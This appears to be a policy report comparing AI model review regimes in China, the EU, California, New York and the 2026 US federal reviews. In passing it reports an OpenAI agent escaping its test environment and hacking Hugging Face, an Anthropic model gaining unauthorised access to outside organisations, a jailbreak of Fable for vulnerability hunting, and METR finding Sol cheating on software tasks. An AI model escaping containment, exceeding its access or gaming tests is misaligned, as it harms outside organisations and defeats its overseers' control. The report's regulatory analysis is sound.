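On paper, registration looks like a notification regime. Article 17 refers to 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which require a company to report its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. Scholars disagreed about whether the new procedure was stricter. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their safety assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which amounts to an approval regime.

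The evidence favours Sheehan's view. The pseudonymous author Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024, and concluded in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that regulators test models before launch and can keep them offline. Pi and colleagues also class the system as approval before market entry, although they found no explicit legal basis for the hands-on testing.

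### From the provincial office to the national one

A company usually makes two filings, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The first describes the algorithm to the national CAC through a website and is largely a formality. The second, for generative AI, goes to the CAC's provincial office and takes much more work.

For the second filing, the company submits its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own safety tests. It also sets up accounts for officials to test the model. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies to do this testing. If the model's answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains it and officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The national CAC then publishes the successful filings in batches.

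Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial officials run their own tests, while others said they only forward the documents. Practice may vary by province. The interviews took place from April to June 2024, and the lawyers described a procedure that kept changing.

One of them said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and apply again. The CAC doesn't publish a list of unsuccessful applications, so outsiders can't tell how many companies are still reapplying or have given up.

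### What a model has to pass

The tests follow a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is legally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that applicants have to meet in practice.

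It lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to individual rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| What the company tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
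| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by blocking every question about politics. Companies must update the question banks at least monthly. They also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly.

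Because the 90 percent threshold applies to all the risks together, it is a weak check on any one of them. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others, such as disclosing trade secrets. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum 20 on trade secrets, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point and could still pass.

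Provincial officials often ask for more than the minimum, according to Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance help, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. That advice dates from the 2024 draft, but the final standard kept the draft's minimums of 2,000 questions and a 95 percent refusal rate.

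### Political answers, data records and dangerous abilities

The system is best at checking political content, because officials can judge it by talking to the model.

The rules on training data are just as detailed. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and in a manual check of at least 4,000 items of the filtered data, at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The company also needs consent to use personal information. But these checks rely heavily on the company's own records. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on copyright and on tracing data to its source are hard to enforce, and Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify what companies submit.

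The 31 risks mostly leave out dangerous capabilities, and none mentions helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping human control. The ban on promoting terrorism might cover some instructions for weapons, but the tests only judge a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and the model may be able to do far more than those answers reveal. Bit Wise points out that the draft did not require testers to try to trick a model into misbehaving. In the final version's output tests, testers likewise only ask the model questions and score its answers. A model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could therefore pass if it gave acceptable answers on the listed topics.

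This was partly a choice. A technical document of February 2024 told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, and the drafters of the national standard removed that passage three months later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than those of any other regime it compares, but do not cover agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

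### How long it takes

Nobody has published measurements of how long registration takes, and the CAC's public lists don't show when a company applied. The best estimate is from Qian, who analysed more than 6,000 registry entries up to November 2025 in *China's AI Landscape*. Qian estimates that registration takes two to five months for a new model, with wide variation, and two to three months for a service that uses an existing one.

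Qian doesn't explain where these figures come from, but the registry offers some support for them. Entries for services using existing models surged about three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and entries for new models surged about six months after the release. Those intervals also include the time companies needed to build their products, so they are rough upper limits on the typical wait. A consultancy's guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), gives three to six months for a new model, also without describing a method.

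The registry is easy to misread. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before R1, but it was for an earlier model. DeepSeek then released R1 under the same name, so the gap does not mean that officials spent seven months reviewing R1.

If the estimate of two to five months is right, a Chinese review takes much less time than an American reactor licence or a standard drug review. It is still long compared with the pace of AI progress. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks the best models can complete grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 during the review.

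### More filings every month

Chinese officials distinguish between "filing", the full procedure described so far, and "registration", a lighter procedure for applications that use a model already on file. The totals below are the CAC's, as reported by Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the policy database Digital Policy Alert, and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

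| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up. The agency accepted 48 filings in the first two months of 2026 and nearly three times as many, 133, in September and October. This increase doesn't prove that companies now wait less, because applications may have grown just as fast.

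Subsidies also inflate the number of filings. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025, and some companies may file mainly to collect the money.

### The lighter route and the missing updates

Suppose a travel agency wants to offer a trip planner that sends each question to DeepSeek's model and displays the answer. DeepSeek has already filed the model, so the agency only has to register the planner with the CAC's local office. The agency must then prominently show the model's name and filing number. This spares officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. In September and October 2026, these registrations outnumbered full filings 224 to 133.

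If the agency trained its own model, it would have to go through the full procedure. The rules therefore encourage small companies to build on models that officials have already reviewed.

Developers have even more freedom when they release a new version of a model. They must report changes to the information they filed within ten working days, and the national standard calls for them to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update, but it doesn't define "important". Qian found that the registry lists families of models and rarely shows new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although R1 made the company famous.

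Consistent with this account, the latest figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China show only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when it accepted 133 new ones. Registered changes can matter little for safety. In November, Apple extended the filing for its AI features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

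A Chinese developer largely decides for itself whether an update matters, unlike a device maker with a change plan approved by the FDA. Officials can still act after launch. In 2026 they penalised two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

### Plans for severe risks

The Chinese government has started to pay more attention to severe risks, but so far mainly outside the registration procedure. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led set of safety tests for large models. The tests address concerns such as leaked data and invented facts, which are closer to those in the existing standard than to weapons or hacking. Mills writes that the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in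 September, extends to agents and open-source models, which anyone can download.

The most ambitious plan became public in November. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes standards that would apply from the development stage and address the danger of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable. A general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* appeared in October 2026.

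China could add such tests without creating a new institution. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing pre-launch assessments could be extended to more severe threats. Provincial officials already have access to models before the public does, but they would need testers with very different skills, since judging whether a model can help design a virus takes more than a list of questions.

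Chinese companies rarely publish safety test results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers had published safety results for 31 of these models, and only nine models had results published by the day of launch. The developers may have run other tests without publishing the results.

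### Did registration hold Chinese developers back?

The answer matters in the United States, where many opponents of mandatory review argue that slowing American developers would help China.

Registration delayed some products. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which only about 45 percent had completed the filing. The other 55 percent may overstate the backlog, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may not have intended to offer them to the public. But that August the CAC's director promised to simplify the process and cut its costs for companies, which suggests that the complaints had some basis. Bit Wise expected some companies to launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers.

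However, the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count kept releasing models rapidly. In 2025 alone, DeepSeek followed R1 with V3.1 and V3.2, and Alibaba and Moonshot each released several models. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a government that swings between control and growth, depending on how it sees China's economy and technological position. Local governments show both aims when they subsidize companies for completing the filing procedure, even though it slows them down.

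These two accounts are compatible because the delay falls mainly on the first public launch. A start-up with a new chatbot has to wait out the whole review before it can earn anything from the public in China. An established developer waits only once and can then improve its model as often as it likes. Both can keep training while officials examine an earlier version.

China's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can review the first release of each model family and still have a fast-moving AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about how much reviewing every new version would slow development. If each review took two to five months, then at Anthropic's 2026 pace a newer version would often have replaced the one under review before the review ended. No one knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced without registration, either. Comparing them with American companies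 doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips.

Waiting for registration may be becoming less costly for the largest developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that a growing share of Chinese AI companies' revenue comes from abroad, where they can sell a model without registering it in China.

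## Laws that require notices and reports: the European Union, California and New York

A company in China must wait for official approval before it offers a new chatbot to the public. In the European Union, California and New York, a developer can release a frontier model without permission, but it must notify the authorities, publish safety documents or report accidents by fixed deadlines. Under these notification regimes, the deadlines apply to the developer, not the agency. All three laws use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide whether to cover it, and progress in AI has already made that test less reliable.

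### Notice before a model exists

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text, and by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use.

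The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will cross it. Suppose a company approves such a training run on March 1, finishes it in June and releases the model in September. Its notice is due by March 15, about six months before the public can use the model. The Commission can use that time to prepare questions, but the company doesn't have to wait for them before releasing the model.

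Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets deadlines for these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and must show in some other way that it meets the duties.

Under the Code, the developer gives a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can come up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim version and the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. GPT-6 Astra went from announcement to wide use in about a week, so with a similar release the office could receive the full report two weeks after most customers had the model. A developer must also update the reports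 for its most capable models at least every six months.

The Code's incident deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model. It has ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

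### The Commission's first requests

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission may evaluate a model even before release. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). At the time of the MAX crashes, the FAA had about 45 people overseeing Boeing's representatives, which was too few for one manufacturer.

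The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and training data.

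That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information. In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), such a warning was new in connection with specific incidents.

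It is less clear whether the Commission could do so in these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers an agent under test. The Commission could reply that the act is meant to make developers manage risks throughout a model's life, which is why the two-week notice can fall due before training ends. If the developers' reading prevails, the European rules will have much the same gap as the Chinese ones, which exclude internal research and use.

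### Systems that their makers certify

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by purpose rather than by how much computation went into them. Some stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. Others are parts of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

Before selling such a system, the maker needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the maker does the check itself and signs a declaration. The maker of a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical traits may do the same only if it fully follows recognised European standards. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has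 authorised to inspect products, must do the check. AI inside a product goes through that product's usual assessment, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. But the maker of a system that keeps learning can describe future changes in the first assessment and then make them without a new one, as under the FDA's change plans.

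The standards matter because the act sets broad goals, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and leaves technical committees to define how to measure them. The law presumes that a system complies if its maker follows a recognised standard. Before legislators had agreed on the final act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and they missed their deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the high-risk rules were postponed partly so that companies would have the standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

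| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | It asks for technical standards by April 2025 |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the "digital omnibus", which would postpone the high-risk rules |
| June 2026 | Parliament and national ministers adopt the postponement |
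| July 27, 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| August 2, 2026 | The original start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin |
| December 2, 2027 | New start date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | New start date for high-risk systems in products, a year later than planned |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose the fixed dates instead, as the Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, but the rules will now start even if the standards aren't ready. The change came into force only six days before the rules were originally due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New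 Rules*, so a careful company had already paid for much of its preparation.

The rules for stand-alone systems now take effect 16 months later than planned and more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them. The delay will also matter after the rules begin, because a system already on sale by then stays exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. Hiring software launched in 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years.

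The rules for general-purpose models took much less time. The 2021 proposal contained none, and legislators added them in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. They still took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules will, because they relied on a Code that experts wrote in about ten months. Even the Code was two months late. It is less precise than a technical standard and lets developers set many of their own risk limits.

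### California and New York

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A developer of such a model has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

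Every developer of a covered model must publish a short report by the time it releases the model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

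The law treats a model as released when someone outside the company first uses it, so in a staged release the report is due when vetted customers get access. The developer can publish the report that same day, which leaves officials no time to act on it before the release. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer defines "substantially" in its own published safety framework. Chinese developers have similar freedom to decide which updates matter.

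California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models their own staff use. They must do this about every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Three months is slow for this purpose, because at the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by nearly 80 percent in that time.

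New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and copies most of California's law, including both triggers and the release report.

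| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
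| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York also forbids large developers from developing or operating a covered model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers little more than the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the act doesn't require the office to approve it, so the requirement differs from a licence. But the office can write rules and may ask for more safety information, a power that California's law doesn't give its agency.

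The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million for a breach in Europe, and up to $1 million for a first violation in California or New York. Covered developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish and report, but neither state's civil penalty for failing to do so applies to them.

The definition of an incident also matters more than the difference between 15 days and 72 hours. Both states mainly define a critical safety incident as a model causing death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company but hurt nobody might therefore not count. Under the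 European Code, the same event would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

### Trust and verification

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, is the fullest assessment of California's approach so far. It presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma much like Collingridge's, in which early rules may not work but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

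The report notes that in the year after the law passed, several hypothetical risks became documented problems, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports on serious incidents (as the narrow definition suggests), and an answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

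The legislature is partly responsible for the first of these gaps. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them to address opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but it gives the state no general power to test a model. California therefore has to rely mostly on what companies tell it, at least until an employee speaks up or an accident happens.

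The assessment's contributors are well informed but not entirely detached. Singer helped write the 2025 California report that first proposed the approach, and since working on the assessment, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. The assessment's case for gathering evidence first is convincing for risks that show up as small accidents before large ones, but weaker for a danger that could arrive with a single release, because the evidence would then come too late.

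### How a computing threshold ages

In 2025 the California working group said computing thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to regulate, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished model, which the company's staff may already be using.

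At that time, lawmakers also had reason to expect frontier models to soon pass 10^26 operations. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below that level but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article mainly about using pretraining loss to set limits on AI development, that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below California's threshold. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, so California's way of counting computation would not put the models over the threshold.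 There may be exceptions, and a commenter in the same discussion guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more.

Developers have learned to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a legal threshold based on computation can miss increasingly capable models. The 50-tonne trigger for reviewing hydrogen stores would have the same flaw if each tonne became more explosive every year. A 49-tonne store would become more dangerous but still not be reviewed, even if its owner had not been trying to avoid review.

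In California, a Claude model below the threshold needs no release report, and the law encourages but doesn't require Anthropic to tell the state about a critical safety incident involving it. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, the company remains covered and must keep a published safety framework, but the framework has to apply only to models above the threshold. Little information has been lost so far, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. The risk is larger with a developer that would publish only what the law requires.

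California lawmakers planned for the threshold to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. But only the legislature can make the change, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about five more flagship models before then.

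New York is in a worse position, because its threshold is out of date before the law takes effect. Its new office can add reporting requirements, but the 10^26 figure is written into the act. The office's first annual report, which may recommend changes, is not due until January 2028. The original act also covered some models trained on the answers of a larger model, an inexpensive way to pass on the larger model's abilities. The amended definition drops this provision.

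The EU's law should last longer because its threshold is ten times lower and still covers a model that took, say, 5 × 10^25 operations. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, subject to objections from Parliament and national governments. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The AI Office would have to notice such a model itself, since the developer would have no duty to send the two-week notice.

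The two states could also lower their thresholds to 10^25, but they would then cover older and weaker models too, and would have to lower the thresholds again later. The revenue test would spare most small companies the heavier duties, but it would also spare a small company that had built a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged this possibility in SB 53, writing that smaller developers' models might one day require another law.

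## The first United States reviews of frontier AI models, 2026

Congress has passed no law that expressly lets a federal agency block the release of an AI model. But in June 2026, a federal directive took one frontier model off the market three days after its launch, and officials kept another from the general public for 12 days. Both events came within a month of an executive order that described government review as voluntary.

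### Developers limit their own releases

The developer of the year's first restricted model chose to withhold it from the public. On April 7 Anthropic announced that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies would get Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. The Deep View's *OpenAI expands Mythos rival to wider audience* describes the group as the launch partners plus 40 other organisations.

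The following week, OpenAI gave vetted users its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and on April 21 it demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that by then both companies were working with government agencies to decide who would get access. Officials therefore had some say over access to frontier models before any order provided for it.

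The government also had its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and focused on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

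### From 90 days to 30

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity. The draft asked developers to share models 14 to 90 days before release, according to a New York Times report cited in techyes' *Trump AI executive order* (2026). President Trump dropped the order on May 21, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing, as Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) recount in *New AI Executive Order*. He worried that it would weaken the American lead over China.

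Accounts differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* says the draft would have made a 90-day review mandatory and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* and the New York Times report describe the sharing as voluntary. If they are right, the final version mainly shortened the window, to at most 30 days.

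That change matters because Anthropic releases a new flagship model every 76 days. A 90-day review of each one would have lasted longer than the gap between releases, while a 30-day review takes up about two-fifths of it.

### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the review.

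Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends on its skill at hacking. The agencies must build a classified set of tests and decide what level of skill qualifies. The director of the NSA then decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. A test of ability won't become outdated as California's computing threshold has, because it can identify a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But a developer can't run a classified test itself, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

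Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected companies on October 1. Under the order, the developer can offer the government access from September 1. The developer and the government jointly choose "trusted partners", such as banks or electricity companies, which can use the model from October 1 to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If that phase lasts two weeks, the public gets the model in mid-October.

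The government has then had the model for 30 days, but the public has waited more than six weeks. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release, as many summaries say. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the practical delay can therefore be longer. The partner phase is meant to give defenders a head start rather than to test the model, so its proper length depends on how fast they can repair their systems.

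On paper, the review is weaker than any approval regime. The order doesn't require the government to reach a verdict within the 30 days, and a developer that hears nothing can go ahead because it doesn't need permission. The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only section 3, so it doesn't stop officials from using their powers under other laws, as they did ten days later.

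### Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

The fullest account of what happened to Anthropic's next model is in *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, to the public on June 9. Trusted organisations continued to get Mythos, the same model without the safeguards.

On June 12 the government barred everyone who was not a US citizen from using either model. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, including citizens.

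Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak let users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable, which Anthropic had tried to prevent. Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. It announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the restrictions, and it restored access worldwide the next day.

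The new safeguard was the visible result of the review. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on later releases, according to reports of a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw, calling the jailbreak "narrow" and saying it gave attackers no more help than they could get from other public models. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable did little for security, since attackers could switch to another model. The repair doesn't show how serious the flaw was, because Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to satisfy the government whether or not it agreed with the government's assessment. There was also no accepted scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic asked the industry to develop one.

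The case shows how quickly a government can act after release when a model runs on its developer's computers. The restriction came three days after launch, while the FAA took 135 days after the Lion Air crash to ground the 737 MAX. A recall this fast reduces the burden on pre-release review, but it can't help once someone has copied the model or used it to break into a network.

### GPT-5.6: a preview instead of a launch

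While Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. Technology policy specialist Adam Conner quotes both OpenAI's announcement and Altman's post in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

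| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public release | |
| June 12 | Export controls; Anthropic suspends access for everyone | |
| June 26 | Still suspended | Preview for selected partners |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces the end of the restrictions | |
| July 1 | Access restored worldwide | |
| July 8 | | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch |

For the last days of June, the public could use neither company's newest flagship.

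It is unclear how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information that McNeal (2026) summarises in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says that the government selected the users. Altman's description is the most informative of the three because he was explaining the arrangement to the staff who had to carry it out.

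The review lasted at least 12 days, the time from preview to clearance. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before June 26, so their assessment began earlier.

The Center for AI Safety describes a specific flaw and repair for Fable. Neither the Center nor Conner describes a flaw or repair for GPT-5.6, and the reported reason for holding it back was a general concern about cyberattacks. The preview covered all three models in the series, but OpenAI said that only the largest, Sol, was more capable than its earlier releases, so it is hard to justify holding back the other two by new capabilities alone.

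METR, an outside evaluator, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. A review triggered only by a model's hacking skill could miss this kind of problem.

Both delays were short relative to the pace of AI progress. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 8 percent in 12 days and 13 percent in the 19 days that Fable was unavailable. Uncertainty was probably a bigger burden for the companies, since neither could look up how long a hold would last or what would end it. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and both companies asked for rules they could plan around.

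### The secret framework

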